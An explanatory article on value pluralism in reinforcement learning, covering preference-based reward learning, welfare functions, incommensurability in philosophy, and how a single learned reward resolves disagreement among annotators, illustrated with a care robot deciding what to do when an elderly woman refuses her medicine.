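# Value pluralism in robots and reinforcement-learning agents

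## Rewards, policies and people who disagree

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, such as safety, privacy and autonomy, which can conflict and do not all reduce to one. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is normally a single number. This is an awkward fit for a robot that works among people, because they care about several things and weigh them differently, while its training favours whatever raises one total.

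Some researchers use a reward vector, with one component for each value. Others look for a few typical value profiles, or value archetypes, that each represent many people. Some also propose having people examine their own values, or debate them with each other, before anyone combines them. All of these approaches start from ordinary reinforcement learning and its vocabulary.

### States, actions and rewards

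Suppose a care robot works in the home of an elderly woman who refuses her evening medicine. The state is the situation at a given moment, including the time, whether she has taken the pill, how many reminders she has had and who else is in the room. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as reminding her, waiting or phoning her daughter. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of the robot's behaviour. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state.

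The standard formal model for this is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five elements, $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that transition, a single real number, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to record anything earlier that matters, such as the number of reminders. Often the agent cannot see the whole state. For example, a robot may be unable to tell whether the woman swallowed the pill or hid it. Ding notes that the problem is then partially observable.

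The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time $t$ is the discounted sum of later rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 8.1. With $\gamma = 0$ only the very next reward counts. A low discount factor would let the peace of leaving the woman alone tonight outweigh the illness that missed doses cause next month, so whoever sets $\gamma$ is already making a small value judgement. (Textbooks also use the word "value" for the return an agent can expect from a state onward. That has nothing to do with values such as safety.)

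The definition does not specify where $R$ comes from. In chess, $R$ is easy to choose, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For the care robot, someone would have to decide how many points to deduct for an unwanted phone call.

### Learning the reward from people

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took up this difficulty with the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple stand-in often produces behaviour that scores well and pleases nobody. Their alternative was to learn the reward from people's comparisons. The method, preference-based reinforcement learning, runs in a loop:

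1. The agent acts under its current policy and produces trajectories. The program cuts short segments from them and pairs these up.
2. A person watches both segments as video clips, one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, calls them equally good, or answers that they cannot compare them.
3. A learning algorithm fits a reward model, here a neural network that scores each step, so that the clips people preferred tend to get the higher totals.
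4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy against the reward model's scores, and the improved policy produces new clips to compare.

Step 3 needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, let $r$ be the total predicted reward over a segment, and the result is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used:

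$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the person prefers the first segment to the second, and $\hat{r}$ is the reward model. The probability of that preference depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. It is 50 per cent when the totals are equal, 73 per cent when the first is higher by 1, and 95 per cent when it is higher by 3. Adding the same constant to both totals doesn't change the probability, so the comparisons determine scores relative to each other but not the zero point.

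Fitting the model means choosing $\hat{r}$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum \left( \mu(1) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

over all the labelled pairs. If the person picked the first clip, $\mu(1)$ is 1 and $\mu(2)$ is 0; for a tie each is one half. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the person actually made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, since people slip now and then however obvious the comparison.

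"Cannot compare" answers were dropped from the data used to learn the reward. That is reasonable if the clip was merely unclear. But someone may also be unable to rank two clips because the values at stake have no common scale (philosophers call this incommensurability), and that person's answer then has no effect on the reward.

The method needed little enough human feedback to be practical. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, in Atari games and simulated robot locomotion. Contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison and between half an hour and five hours for a whole experiment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula. However, the main experiments gave the contractors little reason to disagree about values, because they were not asked what they themselves cared about. They read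 a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then judged which clip did that task better.

Later work varies who labels and how. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) have each user label single segments as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, which takes the user less effort. Their model averages the predicted reward over the segment and applies a logistic curve to get the probability of "good". They also work from recorded trajectories, because live learning requires users to stay involved and can expose them to unsafe behaviour while the robot is still exploring. That seems the only sensible way to begin when medicine is involved.

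*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to supply the labels for a simulated robot arm. The motive is scale, since 1,000 stored segments make 499,500 possible pairs, far more than anyone will label. Such a model may be good at judging whether an arm has finished its task, but it is a doubtful source for what a particular household thinks about unwanted phone calls.

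### Values, preferences, norms

A label in any of these schemes records a preference, a ranking of one option over another. A value is something a person considers worth promoting or respecting, and a preference may or may not express one. The woman may refuse the pill because she wants to run her own life or because it tastes bitter, and both refusals look the same in the data. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that the literature uses values, goals and preferences interchangeably for what a system should be aligned with. They treat values as the most abstract of the three, goals as the form values take in a concrete context, and preferences as priorities among options, based on both values and goals.

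A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects people to follow, such as a care agency's rule that staff report every missed dose. McKinlay and colleagues describe norms as representing the grouped values of stakeholders. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) represents norms only through the transition probabilities. An action that breaks a norm may lead to one state if someone detects and punishes the violation, and to another if nobody does. This keeps the model simple, but an agent that maximises return will break the rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is not what many people who hold a norm intend.

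The same paper has the clearest formal account of the two remaining terms, grounding and value system. The grounding of a value such as "safety" defines what that label means in a given task by ranking or scoring trajectories on that value alone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write the grounding of $m$ values as a list of scoring functions, one for each value. A person's value system is the relative importance they give to each value. Formally, it is a ranking of the options, which the paper represents by a weighted sum of the scores. Only the ratios of the weights affect the ranking, so one can rescale the weights to sum to one.

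Their running example is a choice between two car routes, scored for efficiency and sustainability. The city route gets (−1.8, −2.0) and the motorway (−2.1, −1.2), where the negative numbers stand for time and fuel. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability arrives at

$$2 \times (-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times (-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4$$

and so takes the motorway, although it is the less efficient route and efficiency is the value with the larger weight. A big enough advantage in fuel compensates for a small loss of time.

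According to the paper, the result depends on the units. If a change of unit multiplies the efficiency scores by ten and the weights stay the same, the totals become −38.0 and −43.2, and the driver takes the city route. A statement like "safety matters four times as much as autonomy" therefore means nothing until someone has fixed the scale for scoring each.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone shares one grounding and that people differ only in their weights. They concede that this often fails. Fairness, for example, can mean a balanced give and take or an equal split of the workload, so two people who both put fairness first may want opposite things. No adjustment of the weights will reveal that disagreement.

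### Three sources of plurality

In their review, McKinlay and colleagues describe values that vary between stakeholders, often incompatibly. For example, a provider wants more data to improve a service and its profits, while users want privacy. In the robot's case, the daughter may want a call every time and the mother may want none.

A single person's values can also conflict. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, on which most of the reviewed papers rely, some categories directly oppose each other, such as security and self-direction. The woman may want to stay healthy and may also want nobody to manage her. Even if nobody else were involved, the designer would still have to decide how the robot should act when those wishes conflict.

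Plurality also comes from differences between situations. McKinlay and colleagues give the case of a social care robot whose relevant values change between a patient, a relative and a care professional, possibly as it moves from one room to the next. A skipped vitamin tablet and a skipped heart drug call for different behaviour even if everyone's values stay fixed. This source of plurality is the easiest to fit into a Markov decision process, since a policy already picks its actions by state. The designer must ensure that the state records who is present and which drug was skipped. Adding detail to the state does not, however, remove disagreement between people.

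### The medicine example in numbers

Suppose the robot has three options when the woman refuses. It can remind her once and leave (A), call her daughter immediately (B), or keep reminding her and call later (C). Each option gets a safety score and an autonomy score, where higher is better. A leaves the decision to her but risks a missed dose. B brings help quickly but overrides her. C pesters her and still delays the call, so it gets only moderate scores on both.

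Suppose also that 60 per cent of stakeholders weight safety at 0.8 and autonomy at 0.2, and the other 40 per cent do the reverse. An option's utility for a person is the weighted sum of its scores. Option A's utility for the safety-minded group is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 9 = 2.6$.

| Option | Safety | Autonomy | Utility, safety-minded (60%) | Utility, autonomy-minded (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
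| A: remind once and leave | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| B: call the daughter at once | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| C: keep reminding, call later | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The scores, weights and group sizes in this example are invented, but the formula is the one Kim and colleagues use. They compute the utility of their simulated users as a weighted sum of three scored features of a robot's gait, such as stability and energy use, with weights that sum to one. The example also adopts the assumption of a shared grounding, so both groups agree that calling the daughter scores 9 for safety and 1 for autonomy.

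Each group's favourite is the other's last choice, and C comes second for both. To choose for everyone, one needs a welfare function, a rule that scores an outcome for a group from the utilities of its members. Three are common. For $N$ people with utilities $u_1, \dots, u_N$ they are

$$W_{\text{utilitarian}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i, \qquad W_{\text{egalitarian}} = \min_i u_i, \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} u_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

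or in words the mean, the utility of the worst-off person, and the geometric mean. Two people with utilities of 16 and 4 have a utilitarian welfare of 10, an egalitarian welfare of 4 and a Nash welfare of 8. If the second person drops to 0, the mean only falls to 8, while the other two fall to 0. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) places the Nash criterion between the other two for this reason: a single user with almost no satisfaction drags it towards zero, yet it still rises with broad gains.

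Definitions of egalitarian welfare vary somewhat. Kim and colleagues use the mean utility of the worst-off 30 per cent, or nine of their 30 simulated users. This mean is less sensitive to one unusual user than the strict minimum, which is the utility of the single worst-off user, but it can also obscure one user whom the robot serves terribly.

The mean and the minimum both require a utility of 4 to mean the same for one person as for another. The Nash ranking doesn't need this shared scale, because doubling all of one person's utilities doubles every option's product and leaves their order unchanged. However, utilities must not be negative for the product to make sense. Where whole groups share a utility, as in the medicine example, the mean weights each group by its share of the population, and the Nash formula uses that share as an exponent. Group size doesn't affect the minimum, so one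 dissatisfied person counts as much as 40 per cent of the population.

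## What value pluralism claims

Health, privacy, friendship and knowledge all seem worth having. Monists, who reject value pluralism, think each matters because it contributes to a single basic value, or "supervalue", such as well-being.

Mason's *Value Pluralism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) points out that monists can still recognise many values in everyday choices. On a monist view, painting a picture produces beauty and reading a book produces knowledge, but both matter according to how much of the one basic value they produce. So a designer who scores a care robot's options separately for safety and autonomy hasn't yet committed to monism or pluralism, because both scores might measure contributions to the well-being of the person receiving care.

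Adding up the scores doesn't make the designer a monist either. The philosopher James Griffin argued that people can rank very different goods on a single scale, by their worth to a life, without reducing them to a single value. Mason doubts that "worth to one's life" is anything other than a supervalue. But a reward needs only the scale, so critics of scalar rewards have to show that no such scale exists, which pluralism alone doesn't establish.

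### Berlin's case against a single answer

The best-known modern pluralist is the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin. In a 1988 address published in The New York Review of Books, he said that most of the thinkers he had read when young shared three assumptions: that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together.

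Reading Machiavelli made Berlin doubt that the answers fit together. The boldness and civic pride that build a strong republic are real ideals, and so is Christian humility, but a state cannot live by both. Machiavelli offered no higher standard for choosing between them. Berlin concluded that ultimate values can clash between cultures, between people and within one person, and that a clash doesn't prove any of them false. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, the essay version of the address, he wrote that we have to choose between such values and that every choice may bring a permanent loss.

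Berlin also held that some values are incommensurable, which is a further claim. Two appointments at the same hour are incompatible even when it is obvious which matters more. Cherniss and Hardy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, distinguish three strengths of incommensurability:

- Weak: nobody can say by how much one value outranks another, but a fixed order of importance holds in every case. A robot could follow the rule "safety first, always".
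- Moderate: no single scale or principle measures all values, but people can still judge between them case by case.
- Radical: there is no way to compare the values at all, so a choice between them rests on personal preference or an arbitrary pick.

Berlin rejected a fixed ranking of values. Cherniss and Hardy find the moderate reading of his pluralism, that people can still judge case by case, consistent with everything he wrote, though some of his more dramatic passages suggest the radical one. The difference matters for machine learning because, if the moderate reading is right, a robot has something to learn from people's judgements, even if no formula sums it up.

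Much of the argument for pluralism starts from regret. Suppose the robot was right to phone the daughter. The woman has still lost some control over her own life, and the added safety doesn't make up for it, because it is a different kind of good. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker argued that monists can't explain such regret, since on their view the robot merely chose more of one value over less of it. Thomas Hurka replied that they can. If one person could have had five units of pleasure and another gets ten instead, we can regret that the first person went without. Mason grants this but doubts that monists can count it as a moral loss, because on their view only the total matters morally. Regret therefore gives pluralism some support but doesn't settle the matter, especially as monists can also claim to have the simpler theory.

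### Relativism, moral uncertainty and disagreement

Berlin's critics often accused him of relativism. In his address, he described relativism as treating values like tastes: one person prefers coffee, another prefers champagne, and there is nothing more to discuss. Pluralists, by contrast, think people can understand why someone would live for values other than their own, and can also criticise those values. There are also limits to what counts as a value. Berlin imagined people who worship wood simply because it is wood, and said he could not make sense of them. *Moral pluralism* (Weinstock, 1998) likewise distinguishes pluralism from relativism by the rational constraints that pluralism places on what can count as a moral value.

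On the coffee-and-champagne model, a family that wanted the robot to lock the woman in her room until she took her pill would merely have unusual tastes. A pluralist can say that the family is wrong. It is less clear how firmly Berlin himself could say so. Cherniss and Hardy note that he sometimes seems to call values objective simply because people pursue them, which could make almost anything count as an objective value. His appeal to a shared human nature is a better basis for saying that the family is wrong.

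Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral view is correct. A monist may be unsure whether the one basic value is pleasure or satisfied desire, while a pluralist may be quite certain that safety and autonomy are both basic. A good enough argument could remove the monist's doubt, but the pluralist's two values would go on conflicting however certain she became. (Schemes that let rival moral theories vote are a response to the doubt.)

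Disagreement between people can have causes other than plural values. The daughter may want a phone call because she wrongly believes that the tablet is for her mother's heart, so the two women might share every value and disagree only about what the tablet is for. Conversely, even if everyone agreed on how to weigh safety against autonomy, the robot would still sometimes have to sacrifice one for the other. So neither a 60 to 40 split in a survey nor a unanimous result would settle whether pluralism is true. But pluralism does offer a more charitable explanation when people still disagree once they know all the facts. John Kekes argued that people who can't settle a disagreement need not suspect each other of wickedness.

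### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Philosophers have used "incommensurable" to "cover a jumble of loosely related ideas", according to Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. Her own distinction is the most useful one for robots. She calls two values incommensurable if they lack a common unit that would allow precise comparison, and two options incomparable if no relation of comparison, such as "better than" or "as good as", holds between them. Andersson and Hsieh, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, instead call two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equally good.

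Options can be comparable even when the values at stake are incommensurable. In the medicine example, calling the daughter at once (B) scored 9 for safety and 1 for autonomy. If the robot also tells a neighbour (D), the woman is no safer and has less autonomy, so D scores 9 and 0. D is worse than B however someone weighs safety against autonomy, and even if the two can't be weighed against each other.

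Hard cases may be comparable as well. Williams called it "utterly baseless" to assume that people can weigh two considerations rationally only if a common consideration underlies both. People weigh beauty against cost, for example, without turning either into the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also notes that a comparison is always in some respect. One option can be clearly better than another for autonomy, and the difficulty arises only when someone asks which is better overall.

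### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz gave the standard example of options that resist an overall ranking. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. One might conclude that they are equally good. But if they were, a slightly better legal career, say with a little more pay, would have to beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Chang named this the small-improvement argument. For options A and B, and a slightly improved version of A called A+, it runs:

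1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either, and none of the three standard relations holds between them.

If A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. Premises 2 and 3 together rule that out, so A and B are not exactly equal.

A thoughtful nurse might find neither of the robot's options, A or B, better overall. A gentler voice would improve A a little, because the woman would feel less managed. Yet it seems odd for a gentler voice to decide whether to call the daughter.

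Some philosophers reply that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the nurse just doesn't know which. If so, premise 1 or premise 3 is false, however plausible it seems. This reply is often right in cases involving robots, because the nurse may not know how dangerous one missed dose is. It is less convincing when she knows all the relevant facts and still can't rank the options, since it is hard to say what she doesn't know.

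Others, including Griffin and John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. "Better than" may have similar borderline cases. The argument requires it to be false that A is better than B, but on this view it is neither true nor false. Broome also argued that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, so anyone who accepts vagueness must give up incommensurability. His argument relies on a "collapsing principle" to which critics have found many counterexamples, and Andersson and Hsieh advise caution about his conclusion. A better reason to prefer vagueness is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, and if vagueness explains the hard cases, we don't need a more mysterious explanation.

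Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows the options are incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, parity. Two options are on a par if neither is better, they are too different to be equally good, and they are still comparable. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly worse than Mozart, and so comparable with him. She argues that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Going back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics such as Luke Elson suspect that this repeats the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a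 heap, yet removing enough of them does.

Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity in terms of preferences. One option is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it. Two options are on a par if people may rationally prefer either one. This version is easier to apply to a household, where it means that two equally sensible people could disagree, one favouring the phone call and the other favouring leaving the woman alone.

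### The argument against a scalar reward

These ideas suggest an argument that ordinary reinforcement learning misrepresents some values, because a scalar reward ranks every pair of trajectories and some values are incommensurable. The argument needs a stronger premise than incommensurability, since incommensurable values can still leave every pair of options ranked. It must also show that, for some pairs of trajectories, neither is better than the other and the two are not equally good. The main evidence for this is the small-improvement argument.

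The claim about scalar rewards is a matter of arithmetic. Let $G(\tau)$ be the return of trajectory $\tau$. For any two trajectories, one return is higher or they are equal. Suppose that the nurse's three judgements are correct and that $G$ has to reproduce them:

$$G(A) \not> G(B) \ \text{ and } \ G(B) \not> G(A) \;\Rightarrow\; G(A) = G(B)$$

$$G(A^+) > G(A) \ \text{ and } \ G(A) = G(B) \;\Rightarrow\; G(A^+) > G(B)$$

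The last inequality contradicts her judgement that A+ is not better than B. Giving each option a single number always leads to this contradiction, whatever the units or weights. With equal weights on safety and autonomy, for instance, A and B both score 5. If the gentler voice raises A's autonomy score from 9 to 9.2, A+ scores 5.1, which is higher than B.

A learned reward model makes the problem hard to see at first. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, if A+ has a reward 0.1 higher than B, people are expected to choose it 52.5 per cent of the time, which may fit their answers well enough. But a policy trained to maximise return, with only these two options, will choose A+ every time, so a difference that people barely notice determines whether the daughter gets a call.

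How serious this is depends on which account of the hard cases is right. If the nurse is merely ignorant, a scalar reward could be perfectly accurate and the designer's task is to find the correct numbers. If "better" is vague, any particular numbers are more precise than the facts, though they don't contradict a definite truth. Only on Raz's or Chang's view does the reward rank options that have no ranking. The argument is therefore weaker than it looks, although vagueness would still make exact weights somewhat arbitrary. (The reward hypothesis, which holds that one number can express any goal, assumes a complete ranking as one of its axioms.)

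An engineer might answer that a reward is a tool for producing good behaviour and need not be a true theory of value. Philosophers similarly distinguish what makes an action right from the procedure a person should use to decide. If A and B are on a par, a reward that favours A still leads to an acceptable action. This defence seems good for one evening in one home, but it is less persuasive for a product in thousands of homes, where the same arbitrary number would make every robot resolve the conflict the same way.

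Raz thought that putting a price on some things is itself a mistake. He imagined someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Such an offer usually provokes indignation, because treating companionship as something money could match is incompatible with that kind of relationship. A reward that deducts three points for reading the woman's diary and adds five for discovering a missed dose similarly treats one as able to make up for the other. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. Even so, a family that shares the convention might reasonably not want a robot trained on that reward.

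### Acting without a complete ranking

A robot has to act anyway. Even standing still in the kitchen is an action, and it may mean a missed dose. Whatever the robot does will favour one option over the others, so it can seem to need a complete ranking.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards of justified choice. Optimising means choosing an option at least as good as every other, while maximising, in his sense, means choosing an option that is not worse than any other. In the medicine example, no option is optimal because A and B are unranked, but it is still possible to maximise. Maximising excludes D, which is worse than B, and leaves A, B and C (keep reminding and call later) acceptable unless someone supplies a reason to rank them.

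Chang is not satisfied with this standard. She requires some positive relation between the options, so she would accept a choice between options on a par but not between incomparable ones. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that a choice between incomparable options can be justified too, on grounds meant to be acceptable to people who share Chang's starting point.

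A robot that keeps a set of acceptable options still has to pick one. Raz held that, for humans, reasons make options eligible and the will chooses among them. Mason finds this plausible for choosing between a banana and a pear but doubts that it adequately explains moral choice, where it looks like choosing for no reason. The doubt is stronger for a robot, because there is little reason to prefer its arbitrary pick to the woman's. The robot could ask her which of the acceptable options she wants, or defer to someone she trusts.

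Asking and deferring both have drawbacks in the medicine example. Asking the woman again gives her another reminder, and deferring to her daughter that evening means phoning the daughter, which is option B. It makes more sense to ask the woman beforehand what she wants to happen if she refuses. For a case nobody foresaw, the robot needs a default from the acceptable set, preferably one that is easy to undo.

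Incomplete rankings can also allow a series of permissible choices to end in a worse result. Suppose the robot reminds the woman once and leaves. The next week it switches to calling the daughter, but an hour late, which is slightly worse than calling at once and still unranked against the reminder. Later it switches back to a single reminder, now in a harsher voice. Each switch was permissible, but the harsher reminder is worse than the original one. Broome advises people to stick to a decision unless they are prepared to disown it, and Chang advises them to commit to one option and so create a reason to keep to it. A robot can do something similar if its state records the earlier choice and its policy avoids switching without a new reason.

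Caspar Hare's puzzle about risk is more awkward, because reinforcement learning maximises expected return. Let A and B be on a par, and let A+ and B+ be slightly improved versions that are still on a par with the other option. A fair coin decides what happens:

| Action | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B+ |
| Y | B | A |

X guarantees an improved outcome, which seems to favor choosing it. However, if the coin lands heads, A+ is not better than B, and if it lands tails, B+ is not better than A. Hare recommends X, while Andersson and Hsieh report little consensus. A scalar reward has the advantage of settling the choice, since X has the higher expected return. Anyone who gives up complete rankings needs another rule for cases like this.

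### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A language model can often describe several views instead of choosing between them. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways a model can be pluralistic in *Position*. They use language models as their test case and expect the definitions to extend to other systems.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. For a query $x$, the window $W(x)$ is the set of all answers that have suggestive but inconclusive evidence or that a significant part of the population accepts. The model must present all of $W(x)$, perhaps in a single summary. Someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a badly drawn window can create false balance by including a fringe view.

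A steerable model takes a query and an attribute, such as a value or a school of thought, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects the attribute. A designer must decide which attributes to allow, and broad ones can lead to stereotyped answers. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60 per cent of that population would say yes, the model says yes 60 per cent of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but the model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

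An Overton-pluralistic chatbot that is asked what to do when an elderly parent refuses her medicine can explain the case for phoning a relative and the case for leaving her alone, and the reader decides. A robot in the kitchen can't do both. It can describe the options aloud, which amounts to asking her, but it still has to do one of them, and it can't take back a phone call. Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton pluralism requires long answers with room for several views, but a robot's action can follow only one.

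Distributional pluralism produces a single action each time. With the group sizes from the medicine example, the robot would call the daughter on 60 per cent of the evenings when the woman refuses and leave after one reminder on the rest. The safety-minded group would get an average utility of $0.6 \times 7.4 + 0.4 \times 2.6 = 5.48$ and the autonomy-minded group 4.52, both more than the 4 that everyone gets from compromise C. On any given evening, however, one group gets its last choice, and the woman can't predict whether her refusal will lead to a phone call. Sorensen and colleagues advise against randomness when a system's behaviour needs tight control, as it surely does when a robot gives medicine.

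Steerable pluralism fits a robot best, because a robot set to a particular value system can act on it consistently. But the mother and the daughter may want different settings, and the definition doesn't determine which of them should choose.

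## What one learned reward does to disagreement

Developers seldom decide explicitly whether the mother's setting or the daughter's should take priority. They usually pool everyone's labels, fit one reward model to them and use it to train one policy. The labels still conflict, and fitting the model settles the conflict by a rule that few developers have deliberately chosen.

Suppose the care robot can remind the woman aloud (X) or with a message on its screen (Y). Sixty per cent of people find speech a little handier and gain 1 unit of utility from X over Y. The other 40 per cent hate having visitors hear about their medicine, and they lose 5. If a unit means the same for everyone, choosing X over Y changes mean utility by

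$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-5) = -1.4$$

so Y is better on average. Now ask everyone which option they prefer, and suppose they answer without mistakes. X gets 60 per cent of the labels. The Bradley-Terry model has only one number to fit here, the difference in reward $d = r(X) - r(Y)$, and the fit minimises

$$-\big[\,0.6 \ln \sigma(d) + 0.4 \ln \sigma(-d)\,\big], \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

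The minimum is where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. X has the higher reward, so a policy that maximises reward will speak every time.

More labels of the same kind won't help, because a comparison records the direction of a preference and not its strength. Someone who would lose 50 from X gives the same answer as someone who would lose 0.1. If the 60 per cent gained 5 from X and the 40 per cent lost only 1, X would raise mean utility by 2.6, yet the labels would be identical. No method that uses only these labels can be right about both populations. The 0.41 measures only how lopsided the vote was, not how strong the preferences were. It would be the same if everybody mildly preferred X and pressed the wrong button 40 per cent of the time.

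Real answers are noisier, and the noise carries a little information about how strongly people feel. If each person follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own, those who gain 1 from X choose it 73 per cent of the time and those who lose 5 almost never do. X then gets 44 per cent of the labels and Y's learned reward is 0.24 higher, which is the right order. However, raising the loss from 5 to 50 increases Y's lead only from 0.24 to 0.25, while the mean effect of X falls from −1.4 to −19.4. Labels also reveal less about strength of preference when people answer more consistently. If they answered as though all their utilities had doubled, X would lead again, with 53 per cent of the labels.

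### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they had, or whether visitors were in the room when they answered. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns mostly from well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for students from low-income families. After training, the chatbot mentions the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but the few who need the money lose a great deal.

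Their main theorem identifies the rule that the fit applies. Suppose there are unlimited labels, every pair of options comes up equally often, and the reward model can give each option any score. The learned reward then ranks the options by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here $A$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a random annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, so the count is an average win rate. The proof starts from the fact that, at the minimum of the loss, the model's predicted win rate for each option, averaged over its opponents, equals the observed one. An option's predicted win rate rises with its reward, so a higher win rate means a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

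In the medicine example, the safety-minded 60 per cent rank calling the daughter (B) first, continuing to remind (C) second, and reminding once and leaving (A) last. The other 40 per cent rank them the opposite way. Against the other two options, B has a win rate of 0.6, C has 0.5 and A has 0.4, which matches the majority's ranking. B also has the highest mean utility, at 5.48, but A comes second with 4.52 and C last with 4. So if the daughter's phone is off, a robot with this reward will keep reminding the woman, even though leaving her alone after one reminder would be better on average.

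The Borda rule can also reward lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. Suppose the autonomy-minded group falsely claims to prefer C to A. C then beats A every time, which raises C's win rate to 0.7 and puts it ahead of B. The group gets its second choice, C, instead of its last choice, B, by misreporting a comparison that didn't involve B.

Which option the learned reward ranks first also depends on what other options are in the data. In the X and Y case, a third option Z could be the same screen message in smaller print, which everyone likes less than Y. The majority still prefers speech to either message and the minority prefers either message to speech, so X still beats each rival with 60 per cent of the vote. But Y now wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with X and all of those with Z, an average of 70 per cent, and the fit gives Y a lead of about 0.31. Adding a worse version of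 X instead would have increased X's lead to 1.24. The result of adding Z agrees with mean utility only by luck. Voting theorists call an option like X, which beats every other head to head, a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such options among the faults that reward learning inherits from Borda.

This sensitivity is a practical concern because robot data often includes many clips that show almost the same movement. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group favoured each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306,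 a moderate departure from equal sampling was enough to change the ranking.

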